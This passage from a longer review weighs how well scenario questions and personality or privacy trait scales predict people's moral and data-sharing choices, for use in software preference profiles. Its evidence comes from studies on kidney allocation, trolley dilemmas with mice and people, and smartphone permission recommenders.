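Many of the choices are yes or no. If people divide evenly and the underlying scores are bell-shaped, a correlation of .50 means guessing right 67% of the time, .39 means 63% and .22 means 57%. A question helps less when the split is uneven. In the five EXOSOUL scenarios with known splits, an average of 87% of people gave the majority answer. With that split and a correlation of .50, someone who once gave the minority answer has only about a 36% chance of giving it again. The majority answer is still the best guess for that person, so asking the exact question once would not change any predictions. Real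 answers may be less noisy than assumed here, in which case asking would help more.

The model also treats every new situation as equally different from those already asked about. But helping at the post office surely predicts giving way in a queue better than it predicts stealing fruit. If two situations shared two-thirds of the pattern, a question about one would predict the other at .20 + .20 = .40, slightly better than thirteen questions about unrelated situations. A few well-chosen questions could then replace many random ones, if someone knows which situations are alike for the person answering.

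The calculations also simplify in a way that favours the scenarios. They assume that answers to the scenario questions and later choices express exactly the same general tendency, but that the trait scale correlates with that tendency at only .60. The first assumption is plausible if the later choice is another stated choice. If it is a real act, the tendency in what people say might also correlate at only .60 with the tendency in what they do. Thirteen questions would then predict one new act at .23, about as well as the trait scale does, and a single question would predict it at .12.

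Finally, the comparison is per question and doesn't account for the time each question takes to answer. EXOSOUL's scenarios took people about two minutes each, including the ratings of reasons. Its earlier trait questionnaire had about fifty statements, and at the pace the students answered them, a scale of ten would take about three minutes. In that time, a person could answer one and a half scenarios, and in the original example the scale is worth about one and a third scenarios. Per minute of Alice's time, the two methods would therefore be nearly equal at predicting her choices in new situations.

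## What happens when both kinds of question are tested on the same outcome?

Calculations like these only show which method should predict better if the assumptions hold. The closest to a direct comparison is a study of Harvard students from the 1960s, in which scenarios predicted better than traits but had an unfair advantage. Research on privacy is closer to the decisions software has to make, but it mostly tests one method at a time.

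### Favours for a friend

In the 1960s, researchers at Harvard gave a group of undergraduates questionnaires in each of their four years there. The students were all men and mostly white. Bollich, Hill and colleagues used these records in *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* (2016) to study whether moral decisions and personality develop together. Depending on the analysis, 250 to 519 students had answered the relevant questions in their first year and 197 to 376 in their final year.

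Sixteen scenarios set loyalty to a friend against a rule. In one, you are a drama critic deciding whether to give a good review to a friend's play that isn't good. In another, you catch a friend cheating in an exam you are supervising. The students said whether they would help the friend and, separately, how obliged they felt to do so. The researchers combined the sixteen decisions into one score and the sixteen ratings of obligation into another.

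The students also rated themselves on qualities such as neatness and dependability, to measure conscientiousness, and generosity and sincerity, to measure agreeableness. Bollich and colleagues expected conscientious students to stick to the rules and agreeable ones to help their friends.

| First-year measure | Correlation with final-year decisions to help | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the same 16 scenarios | .53 | 28% |
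| Conscientiousness | −.31 | 10% |
| Agreeableness | −.14 (could be chance) | 2% |
| Felt obligation in the same 16 scenarios | .14 | 2% |

These are latent correlations, meaning they are corrected for measurement error. Earlier decisions explained almost three times as much of the variance as conscientiousness did. Agreeableness did not help predict decisions. Its correlation with decisions in the same year was .04 for first-year students and −.08 for final-year students, compared with −.26 and −.22 for conscientiousness.

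Conscientiousness helped predict students' moral decisions in their final year, because conscientious students were stricter from the start and tended to stay that way. Bollich and colleagues found no meaningful effect of first-year traits on how students' decisions changed, so conscientious students were no more likely than others to become stricter or more lenient. The researchers conclude that personality has little to do with moral decisions, which is fair for agreeableness but too strong for conscientiousness.

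The obligation ratings predicted later decisions less well than a self-rating of neatness and dependability did, even though they came from the same students and the same sixteen stories. A student may feel that he owes his friend a good review and still refuse to write it. As the principle of compatibility implies, a scenario question has to match the action being predicted as well as the setting.

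### Does the trait add anything?

Software could use both kinds of answer, so it matters how much each improves prediction once the other is known. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. Employers face the same question when they use a personality scale and consider adding a situational judgement test, which describes problems at work and asks applicants how they would respond.

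The college study gives enough figures to work it out. With two predictors, the variance they explain together depends on how well each predicts the outcome (*r*₁ and *r*₂) and on how much they overlap (*r*₁₂):

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

Final-year decisions correlate at .53 with first-year decisions (*r*₁) and at −.31 with first-year conscientiousness (*r*₂), and these two predictors correlate at −.26 with each other (*r*₁₂). Together they explain 31% of the variance in final-year decisions. First-year scenario answers explain 28% on their own and conscientiousness explains 10%, so asking about conscientiousness adds little if the scenario answers are already available.

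However, the outcome was the scenario questionnaire itself, which the students answered a second time. This favoured the scenarios, because each questionnaire best predicted its own later scores. First-year conscientiousness correlated .69 with final-year conscientiousness, compared with −.04 for first-year decisions. A neutral outcome, such as whether a student actually covered for a friend, would have made the comparison fairer. Bollich and colleagues say it is unclear how well their scenarios predict behaviour.

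The trait measure was also rather crude. It combined a few self-ratings with parts of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, an old personality test, and omitted Honesty-Humility, the trait that best predicts cheating.

The study's test also differs slightly from situation-level elicitation, because the researchers added up the answers instead of keeping them separate. The total doesn't show how often students gave the same answer to the same scenario, which developers would need to know before letting software rely on one stored answer.

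Predictions of a single decision would have been much weaker than the .53 suggests. The first-year decision score had a reliability of .70, which for sixteen scenarios implies a correlation of only about .13 between any two of them. By a rough calculation from these figures, a student's first-year total would correlate at about .17 with his answer to one new scenario of this kind four years later. Conscientiousness would correlate with that answer at about −.09 if its measure had a reliability of .60. If students divided evenly on the new scenario, guesses based on the first-year total would be right about 57% of the time, and guesses based on conscientiousness about 54%.

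Bollich and colleagues also report that students became more willing to help friends over the four years. A shift everyone shares doesn't affect the .53, but software that stored a student's first-year answers would eventually underestimate his loyalty. The size of the shift is uncertain because their estimate of .402, read as a simple average change, would mean the share of favours granted rose from 48% to 88%, which seems too large.

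### Would narrower traits do better?

Conscientiousness combines several tendencies, some of which may matter more than others for a given choice. A tidy student is not necessarily strict about exam rules, so a measure of dutifulness alone might have predicted the students' decisions better.

Jaber, Al-Samarrai and colleagues (2022), in *Does General and Specific Traits of Personality Predict Students' Academic Performance?*, tested this idea on grades rather than moral choices. They gave personality questionnaires to fifth-year dental students at Ajman University in the United Arab Emirates and compared overall conscientiousness with its six facets, which include order, self-discipline and dutifulness. Overall conscientiousness correlated at .30 with average grades, so it explained 9% of the variance, and adding the six facets explained another 15%. For marks in clinical work, the facets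 added 10%. Dutifulness was the most useful facet, correlating at .35 with both outcomes.

Part of this gain is due to chance, because any extra predictor improves the fit to the people already in the data. In a group of 170, six facets unrelated to grades would explain about another 3%. The average grades also covered the students' first four years, so the study tested the questionnaire against results the students already had. Still, the gain for grades is several times larger than chance would produce, which suggests that one overall score can lose useful information.

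Researchers can go further and use each statement in a questionnaire as a separate predictor. A person's answer to the Honesty-Humility statement about bribes might then be the main predictor of whether she takes one, and her answers about luxury might add little. This makes the two methods more alike, because a single statement about bribery is already close to a question about a specific situation.

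It also requires far more data. If researchers used fifty separate statements to predict the grades of 170 students, the statements would appear to explain about 30% of the variance even if none had anything to do with grades. The researchers would have to test the resulting formula on new people before trusting it. Splitting a trait doesn't always improve prediction, either. In the pooled cheating studies, the four facets of Honesty-Humility predicted lying about equally well, so weighting them differently would have helped little.

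### General views about privacy

General questions can also be narrower than a trait because they concern one subject. Privacy is the best-studied example. Alan Westin, who ran more than thirty privacy surveys between 1978 and 2004, classified people by their responses to three statements: that consumers have lost all control over how companies use their personal information, that most businesses handle it properly, and that existing laws and practices give reasonable protection. He called people who gave the worried response to all three privacy fundamentalists, those who gave it to none unconcerned, and everyone else pragmatists.

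Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014), in *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000*, tested whether these types predict what people say they would do. They recruited 884 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them Westin's statements and several other scales. A week or more later, each participant received three scenarios drawn at random from twenty. In one, a marketing company offers $1,000 and free genetic testing in exchange for the rights to all your medical records. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to accept.

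The three types did not differ significantly on any of the twenty scenarios. A person's type explained 2% of the variance in the answers on average, and at most 7%. That average is only slightly above the 1.6% that three randomly formed groups would be expected to explain with about 128 people answering each scenario.

The average is better evidence than the lack of significant differences. Woodruff and colleagues used a strict significance threshold because they ran many tests, and each scenario had few people, so they would have missed a true correlation of .20 in any given scenario more than half the time.

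The researchers also considered whether people with strong views about privacy might accept the same offers as everyone else because they don't foresee the consequences, but mind more when something goes wrong. They told participants what would follow from sharing their data and asked again. In one version of the medical records scenario, the data help to find a cure for a deadly disease. In another, the participant loses their job because the genetic test wrongly suggests that they may fall seriously ill. Across 74 such outcomes, the types still did not differ significantly.

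Westin's statements may be part of the reason, since they are about what companies and laws do rather than what the respondent wants. Someone who believes companies already know everything about her would count as a fundamentalist, but she might give a shop her phone number for a discount because she thinks she has nothing left to protect.

People's answers also depend on which companies they have in mind. In a separate survey by Woodruff and colleagues, 37% of respondents were fundamentalists when the statements referred to companies in general, but only 18% were when the statements referred to Amazon. *Measuring Privacy* similarly argues that survey questions which leave out the context are highly ambiguous, and that people make quite nuanced judgments about specific cases of sharing information.

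Personality predicted answers little better than Westin's types did. Woodruff and colleagues used nine personality scales, including a short Big Five test and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Only extraversion and two measures of how readily people reveal things about themselves had detectable effects. A one-point difference on any of these changed the answer by less than a tenth of a point.

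Participants' views of the particular situation mattered more. Each extra point of perceived risk lowered the stated likelihood of sharing by about a third of a point. This is weaker support for specific questions than it appears, because participants rated the risk in the same sitting as they answered the scenario, and someone who has just turned down an offer will tend to describe it as risky. A better test would have used each person's answers to two scenarios to predict their answer to the third. The paper doesn't include such a test, so although it shows that one set of general questions failed, it doesn't show that specific questions would have succeeded.

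Biselli, Steinbrink and colleagues (2022) tried to build a better sorting questionnaire in *On the Challenges of Developing a Concise Questionnaire to Identify Privacy Personas*. They started with 81 questions about what Germans know about privacy and how they protect it, and cut them to eleven. A cluster analysis of 656 people's answers produced three groups much like Westin's. But the questionnaire's reliability and validity were so low that the researchers advise against using it in its current form.

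### A result in favour of general questions

Davide Di Ruscio, Paola Inverardi of EXOSOUL and two colleagues conclude in *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* that a compact set of general privacy questions distinguishes users better than a complex set about fitness. The same conclusion appears in the abstract of the 2024 journal version.

Their data came from an earlier study of privacy in fitness apps, which used a questionnaire and a simulator. Of the 444 entries, 202 concerned fitness, 113 concerned the app, and the team called the other 129 generic. To compare two users, they turned each user's answers into a list of numbers, gave rarer answers more weight, and calculated how similar the lists were. The *k*-medoids algorithm then divided the users into groups, each built around one typical member.

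The team did this with different sets of questions and checked which set produced the clearest groups. They used the silhouette value, as the EXOSOUL researchers had, and a measure of how close together the members of each group were. Their detailed results don't match their conclusion:

| Sets compared | Set that produced the clearest groups |
|---|---|
| Fitness, app and generic questions, and combinations of them | App questions |
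| Only the privacy questions from each set | Fitness questions |
| Five subsets of the generic questions | Time spent answering |

Generic questions alone produced less distinct groups than either fitness or app questions. They did better once the team added six app questions that could apply more widely, such as whether the company behind the fitness tracker can be trusted with personal information. The team calls this combination the best, even though they report that the app questions ranked first. The combination was also larger than the app set, with 135 entries compared with 113.

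The last row of the table shows why separating users into groups is different from predicting their choices. Grouping people by how quickly they answer a questionnaire may produce two distinct groups without showing whether a fast respondent would share her location. The groups help predict choices only if their members also choose similarly on something the researchers did not use to form the groups.

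Users had described themselves as one of four types, such as "unconcerned" or "advanced user", and the team used a neural network to predict each person's type from their other answers. The chance that the network ranked a random member of a type above a random non-member never reached .65, compared with .50 for guessing. For 96% of users, a very similar user had chosen a different label. The team concludes that people misjudge their real category, but such categories may not exist. Either way, users' answers to the most general question in the data, which type of person they are, had little connection with their more detailed answers.

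The network did much better, between .76 and .85, at recovering the groups that the clustering algorithm had formed. But the users' answers had determined those groups, so this result has the same problem as EXOSOUL's 98.7%.

The team ran a more informative test with its recommender system, PisaRec. It hid some of each user's settings, used the rest to find the most similar users, and recommended what those users had chosen. Precision is the share of recommended settings that the user had chosen, and recall is the share of the user's hidden choices that the system recommended.

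| Share of a user's settings that the system could see | Highest precision | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .70 | Below .40 |
| 30% | .80 | .48 |
| 50% | .85 | .73 |

This counts as prediction because the system had to guess choices it had not seen. The best precision and the best recall need not occur together, since a longer list of recommendations catches more of a user's choices but usually includes more mistakes. The team gives no baseline, such as the precision of recommending the most popular settings to everyone. They also did not test whether the system does better starting from general questions or specific ones, so its success isn't evidence that general questions work better.

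Even if that claim were correct, it would have little bearing on trait questionnaires. A trait statement about harming innocent people doesn't mention data, companies or phones, whereas a general privacy question is at least about the right subject. Many of the team's generic questions were even more specific, because 91 of the 129 entries concerned what users would disclose in the app. They resemble Davidson and Jaccard's question about birth control pills, which fell between their most general and most exact questions.

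### An assistant that asks about real apps

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University built an assistant that comes much closer to a working preference profile. It asks smartphone users a few questions and recommends the rest of their permission settings. According to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), setting the permissions on a smartphone takes well over a hundred decisions, and few people want to make them all.

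To build the profiles in *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) recruited 84 Android users, nearly all men and half aged 23 or younger, and gave them an app for controlling permissions. In the second week, the app sent them a daily message about how often other apps had used data such as their location or contacts, and often about the likely purpose. The researchers wanted settings that people had thought about, because many users don't know what their apps are doing.

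The researchers then grouped users into profiles based on their actual settings, the type of app, the permission and its purpose. The assistant asks new users about apps on their own phones and uses a decision tree to match them to the profile that best fits their answers. It therefore predicts a person's other choices from a few specific ones and from the choices of similar people.

In a later field study with 72 people, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (*Follow My Recommendations*) found that users adopted 78.7% of the assistant's recommendations. Although daily messages then encouraged users to review their settings, they changed only 5.1% of the recommended settings they had adopted, so they accepted and kept about 75 of every 100 recommendations.

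These were real settings on people's own phones, which makes the result more convincing than answers to hypothetical scenarios. But accepting a recommendation is easier than making the same choice unprompted. Some users may have agreed because they assumed the recommended settings were best, and later kept them because changing them was a nuisance.

Many of the choices were also easy to guess. In the first study, participants allowed 81% of the permissions. For about half the combinations of permission and app type, at least 80% of participants made the same choice. For example, they always gave photography apps access to the camera and never gave reference apps access to contacts.

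The same participants scored high on a standard questionnaire about privacy concern. They refused fewer than one in five requests, though anyone relying on that score alone might have expected them to refuse most. The score also wouldn't have shown which requests they would refuse. They denied 41% of requests for their call logs but only 5% of requests for the camera, and they were more likely to refuse when the purpose was targeted advertising than when the app needed the data to work.

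It is still unclear how much the assistant's personal questions contributed. To find out, Liu and colleagues could have given some users identical recommendations based on what most people choose, and others recommendations based on a general privacy questionnaire. If users had accepted either kind nearly as often as the assistant's recommendations, the specific questions would have added little.

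## Do stated choices hold up later, and when the stakes are real?

The phone assistant asks its questions once and relies on the answers from then on, as most systems that use preference profiles would. This works only if people would give the same answers later and act on them. Researchers have tested the first condition by repeating their questions, and the second by turning imaginary decisions into real ones.

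### The same patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life they would gain, number of elderly dependents, time spent waiting, hours a week they could work afterwards and how overweight they were. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, in a new order each time to make them harder to recognise.

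The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers (19 and 52 people, respectively). People who answer that many questions may answer more carefully than most users of an app.

Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy. In one, Patient A would gain 20 years and has two dependents, while Patient B would gain five years and has none. The other three were meant to divide people. In one, Patient A would gain 25 years but could work only ten hours a week, while Patient B would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours and has waited longer.

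Stability is the percentage of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks Patient A in eight sessions out of ten is 80% stable. The measure can't fall below 50%, and it slightly overstates consistency. Someone who decided each of twenty answers by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

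| Pair of patients (larger study) | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three undisputed pairs | 99% or more | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First disputed pair | 63% | 85.8% |
| Second disputed pair | 53% | 86.4% |
| Third disputed pair | 72% | 87.9% |

The abstract says that participants changed their answers to disputed pairs about 10 to 18% of the time, although the averages for individual pairs imply 10 to 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer to any of the six pairs. Accidental clicks can't explain much of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

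### Why some answers change

People might waver because they rush, because they have too much to compare, or because the two patients seem about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that rushing was the cause. On the disputed pairs, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the second pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The amount of information didn't explain the wavering either, because answers were 99% stable on an undisputed pair that, like the disputed pairs, differed in all five characteristics.

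To test whether close calls were to blame, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic. They used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of choosing Patient A depend on the weighted differences between the two patients:

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_j \beta_j \,(x_j^A - x_j^B)$$

Here, *x* is a patient's value on a characteristic, such as years gained, and *β* is the weight the participant gives it. A total near zero means the patients are almost tied for that participant. On the disputed pairs, the size of this total correlated at .43 with stability, so people changed their answers more often when the patients were nearly tied.

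This evidence is partly circular because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Someone who kept switching their answer to a pair would therefore tend to get a total near zero for it. The longer response times are better evidence that difficulty matters, because the researchers measured them separately.

If closeness is the cause, some of the instability is harmless to the person answering. If Alice's answers vary because she doesn't much mind who gets the robot, a wrong prediction does her little harm. But the people affected may mind a great deal, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. For example, a patient who needs a kidney cares who gets it.

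They also trained a statistical model on each session of each participant and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Boerstler and colleagues find this small difference surprising. But each model in the same-person comparison was trained on one session, while the models of different people were trained on all their sessions and so contained less noise. Even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, predictions from models of different sessions matched only 89% of the time. The comparison therefore understates how consistent people are across sessions.

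### A ceiling on prediction

Instability limits how well any stored answer can predict the next one. Suppose a person picks her usual patient 86% of the time and each answer is independent of the last. Two answers agree if both are her usual choice or both are the other one:

$$P(\text{agree}) = .86^2 + .14^2 = .74 + .02 = .76$$

Software that stores one answer would therefore predict the next correctly 76% of the time, and it could not do better without more information. If it asked three times and stored the majority answer, it would be right about 82% of the time. Even if her usual choice were known for certain, the software could not be right more than 86% of the time.

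Participants varied widely in how often they wavered, which raises average agreement slightly. Given the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report for the second disputed pair, two answers from the same person would agree about 80% of the time. Guessing the majority answer for everyone would be right only 53% of the time on that pair, so a single stored answer would still be very useful. For the undisputed pairs, a stored answer and the majority answer would each be right about 99% of the time. It is therefore worth asking Alice only about the disputed pairs, which are also the ones on which she is most likely to change her mind.

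Boerstler and colleagues cite similar findings by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who repeated dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Between 8 and 20% of participants changed their answer about whether someone should make the sacrifice. The kidney percentages are similar, but they measure how often a person departs from her usual answer, not how often her answers differ between two occasions. A person who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on about 24% of pairs of occasions. The answers to the sacrificial dilemmas were therefore probably at least as stable as those about disputed kidney patients.

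Trait scales appear much steadier. The EPQ-5's retest reliability in the German study was .86 for idealism and .81 for relativism. If people divide evenly on a kidney question, agreement of 76 to 80% corresponds to a correlation of only .52 to .60. But each EPQ-5 score averages five statements. The usual formula for shortening a test gives a rough idea of how stable one statement would be:

$$r_{\text{one}} = \frac{r_{\text{five}}}{5 - 4\,r_{\text{five}}}$$

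The result is .55 for idealism and .46 for relativism. One answer about a kidney is therefore about as stable as one answer about a moral principle. So most of the trait scale's advantage comes from averaging. The kidney figures are also close to the .50 that the hypothetical model of Alice's choices gave for one question about the same situation.

### One mouse or five

A person can give the same answer every week and still not act on it. In 2018, psychologists at Ghent University in Belgium tested whether people act on their stated choices by making students decide whether to give a mouse an electric shock.

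Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, first gave 208 students an online questionnaire with ten dilemmas like the trolley problem. The students rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be in each dilemma to choose the option that harms fewer people. They also filled in scales for traits that earlier research had linked to answers to such dilemmas: enjoyment of hard thinking, concern for others, readiness to take other people's perspective, psychopathy and moral identity. The researchers added a scale for empathy for animals as a control.

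One to two weeks later, the students came to the laboratory one at a time. They saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button that would send it to the single mouse instead. The machine didn't deliver any shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards. 192 students made this decision. Another 83 students answered the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do.

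Of the students who faced real mice, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only imagined it. Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted the imagined decision, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (an odds ratio of 1 would mean no link). For the real decision, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = .41). None of the traits predicted the real decision either, though some correlated as expected with the dilemma answers. For example, psychopathy correlated at .24 with approving of the option that harms fewer people.

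The dilemma answers did predict how the students experienced the decision. Students who had approved more of harming one to save several felt less uncomfortable and had fewer doubts, and if they pressed the button, they did so faster. A profile based on the dilemmas would have shown who was likely to find the decision hard, but not who would press the button.

It isn't clear how real the stakes felt to the students. Bostyn and colleagues argue that the students found the setup convincing, since most felt very uncomfortable and only 12 were certain that no shock would come. But on average, the students said they had been 55% sure that the mice were safe. The results stayed the same when the researchers took these doubts into account.

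### Did the dilemmas really fail?

The paper drew four published commentaries. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, reply to all of them.

Evans and Brandt made the most damaging statistical objection, which also applies to the study of psychopathic traits by Tassy and colleagues. Although the dilemmas significantly predicted the imagined decision but not the real one, Evans and Brandt found no significant difference when they compared the two relationships directly.

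Bostyn and Roets accept the point but reply that the study was too small for this test. It had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference, mainly because only 83 students made the imagined decision. They also calculate that, given their data, a weaker link for real behaviour is about 1.5 times more credible than no difference, which they acknowledge is far too little to settle the matter.

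They have better grounds for saying that the part of the study with real mice was large enough to detect a link as strong as the one for imagined mice, since it had a 97% chance of doing so. They convert the odds ratio of 2.14 for imagined mice into a correlation of about .21, and the same conversion turns the 1.35 for real mice into about .08. But based on the published test statistic, the true correlation for real mice could plausibly be anywhere from about −.11 to .27, so a useful link is still possible. The estimate is imprecise partly because only about 30 students let the five mice take the shock.

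Plunkett and Greene (2019) agree that studying hypothetical judgments can't replace studying real decisions, but argue that the researchers overlooked evidence in their own data. The students had also rated how appropriate it was to refuse to do the harm. Plunkett and Greene found that the difference between the two ratings came close to predicting the real decision, and that the link was significant in a one-tailed test, which only looks for a link in the expected direction. Bostyn and Roets object that subtracting the ratings discards information and that the second rating on its own predicted nothing else. They are right to be cautious, because trying several ways of scoring the same answers will sometimes produce a link by chance.

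Plunkett and Greene also argue that the aim of trolley research is to explain how people think in general, not necessarily how one person differs from another. This is a fair defence of the dilemmas, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to include Alice's answers in her profile.

The researchers also never asked the students beforehand what they would do about the mice. The students instead judged what was appropriate in dilemmas about people, which, by the principle of compatibility, is a poor match for a real decision about mice. The experiment therefore shows that general attitudes towards sacrifice predict one act badly, which is less surprising than if the students had contradicted their own answers about mice.

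### Real shocks for real people

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues later ran two similar studies with human volunteers, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025). The 794 participants across both studies first answered traditional dilemmas. Two weeks later, each faced three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder. The shocks were real this time, although the three people were working with the researchers.

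This time, people's earlier answers predicted their behavior. The paper calls the link moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers. Both descriptions are compatible with the mouse experiment, which could not rule out a correlation of about .20. The newer result deserves more weight because the study tested about four times as many people and involved harm to humans, as most of the dilemmas do.

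After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched. Bostyn writes that the first decision "told us nothing" about the second. That is compatible with two-thirds of participants repeating their choice. If 79% of people choose the more popular option each time and the two choices are unrelated, about 67% will still choose the same option twice. A high rate of repetition is therefore evidence of personal consistency only if it exceeds the rate that the overall split would produce by chance.

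Most participants who switched their choice the second time did so to share out the pain. One said they had deliberately reversed their earlier choice. To the experimenter, the situation was the same as a few minutes earlier, but by then some volunteers had suffered and others had not. An earlier answer to "would you shock one person to spare two?" could not predict the switch, because fairness between the volunteers only became relevant the second time.

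Participants also gave reasons beyond the usual two of saving the most people and refusing to do harm. Some spared the person sitting alone because the other two at least had each other. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Predicting such choices would require asking about these considerations, which a standard trolley dilemma doesn't mention.

### Answers from years earlier

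*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two methods on a real outcome. The study brought back 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas and filled in trait scales four to five years earlier, and gave them a trolley problem about money. Bags on the two tracks represented one-dollar bonuses for other participants, and the trolley would destroy the bags on the main track unless the decision-maker sent it to the side track. The researchers later picked some decisions at random and carried them out.

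People who had always chosen to save the most lives in the earlier dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to save the most bonuses every time, a useful difference after more than four years. The other comparisons between old and new choices were weaker or were based on few people. For example, people who had once let the trolley hit the larger group were more likely to let it destroy more money, but only about 5% of participants did so.

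The trait scales covered psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and everyday sadism, along with three "light" traits such as faith in humanity. They had predicted the same people's hypothetical choices but mostly failed to predict their real ones. In the clearest result for immoral choices, people with darker traits were, contrary to expectations, less likely to let the larger number of bonuses go. Dark traits did predict somewhat more money-saving choices when there were bags on both tracks. Any effect of the traits should have been easier to detect in this sample, because about 80% of participants came from the darkest and lightest quarters of the original group.

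Scenario answers predicted better than traits in Dickinson's study, but the test favored them because the outcome was another trolley problem. The decision-maker's own dollar was safe whatever happened, so a ruthless person had nothing to gain by choosing ruthlessly. Honesty-Humility, which Dickinson did not measure, did predict who lied in the cheating studies, where people could gain by lying.

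A short reasoning test predicted choices better than the personality scales did. For each extra correct answer out of six, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to save the most bonuses throughout. Dickinson suggests that careful thinking may partly explain the link between the old answers and the new ones. If so, this would help with prediction, but part of what looks like a stable moral preference would be a difference in how carefully people work through a problem.

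### When nearly everyone acts differently

Other experiments compare what one group says it would do with what another group does. They show how far answers and behaviour can differ at the group level, but not whether a person's answer predicts what that person will do.

In one such experiment, reported in *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), 20 people received £20 each and could spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to reduce the electric shocks that another person would receive. They could keep whatever was left, and a random draw could multiply it by up to ten. They watched what they believed was live video of the other person's hand as the shocks arrived. Another 26 people read a description and said what they would do.

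The 20 people who faced the real decision kept £12.52 on average, while those who only imagined it said they would keep an average of £1.53. All 20 kept some of the money, but only 7% of the other group said they would keep any. People who doubted the setup showed no sign of behaving differently.

Part of this gap comes from the written question, which asked people only whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of the answers are what you would get if two of the 26 people said they would keep all the money and the other 24 said they would keep none. The real version let people pay for a weaker shock and keep the rest, and many probably did. Someone who said "I would pay" and then spent £8 on milder shocks would count as a large discrepancy, even though the written version didn't include that option.

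Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, used virtual reality to put people on a footbridge above a runaway trolley, where they could push a large man off the bridge to save five others. In the first study, 10% of those who read the dilemma said they would push him, but 70% of those in virtual reality pushed him. In a second study, with members of the public instead of students, the figures were 10% and 63%.

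| Decision | Said they would | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| Keep some money while someone else gets shocks | 7% | 100% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to save five (virtual reality) | 10% | 63% to 70% |

Pushing the man in virtual reality harmed nobody, so it is better evidence of the effect of seeing and hearing a situation than of the effect of real stakes. A voice in the headset also told participants that they could save the people by pushing the man, and to do it now if they were going to. It added that the choice was theirs, but some may still have taken the message as a hint to push. The researchers did rule out the joystick itself as an explanation. Participants who answered written dilemmas with a joystick responded much like those who used a keyboard.

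The results for traits were unreliable. In the first study, people who scored low on Honesty-Humility were more likely to push the man in virtual reality (*p* = .047). In the second, Francis and colleagues found no such link (*p* = .79). Only 20 people were in virtual reality in the first study and 30 in the second, so neither result is strong evidence.

Real stakes can also make people less willing to cause harm for the greater good. Critics of the mouse experiment cited their own earlier work, in which participants could make one child in a Ugandan orphanage lose a donated meal so that five others would keep theirs. Among British participants, 91% said they would do this, but 80% did when the meals were real. Software therefore can't correct everyone's answers with one general rule, such as assuming that people are more willing to sacrifice one for many than they say.

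A shift in the average is a different problem from a weak link between a person's answers and actions. If everyone kept £11 more than they said they would, software could add £11 to each answer once it had data on actual behaviour. But if real stakes changed who kept more than whom, the answers would be of little use even after that correction.

### Error, circumstances or self-presentation?

The mouse experiment allows a rough estimate of where the link between answers and acts is lost. The ten dilemmas formed a reliable scale, with an alpha of .86. A single decision is noisier. If a decision about mice is about as repeatable as a disputed kidney choice, two such decisions by the same person would correlate at about .52. Even if the dilemmas measured exactly what drives the decision, the correlation between them would then be only

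$$\sqrt{.86 \times .52} = .67$$

The actual correlation between answers to the dilemmas and the imagined mouse decision was about .21. Both measures were hypothetical, so the drop from .67 came from differences between the situations they described, not from real stakes. When the stakes were real, the correlation fell further to about .08, but this smaller drop could be due to chance.

Gawronski and Ng also attribute some of the mixed findings on whether dilemmas predict behaviour to noise, because many studies measured responses to dilemmas and behaviour with a single observation each. Observing several acts would help researchers, but it would not help software that has to predict a single act.

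Noise can't explain the large shifts in averages. Careless answers would move the results towards an even split, but they wouldn't turn a 10% minority into a 63% majority. Either the real situation contains something the description leaves out, or people describe themselves as better than they are.

Two findings from FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that missing circumstances explain a good deal of the difference between imagined and real choices. First, they asked 88 other people to predict whether participants would inflict more or less harm when the decision was real. Nearly three-quarters expected less harm, but participants inflicted more. These people were predicting strangers' behaviour and had no need to make themselves look good, so they seem to have sincerely misjudged the situation. Second, when the researchers gradually added context to the imaginary version in a further study,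 the answers moved closer to real behaviour. People could still have given flattering answers without consequence, so the added detail must have helped them imagine what they would do.

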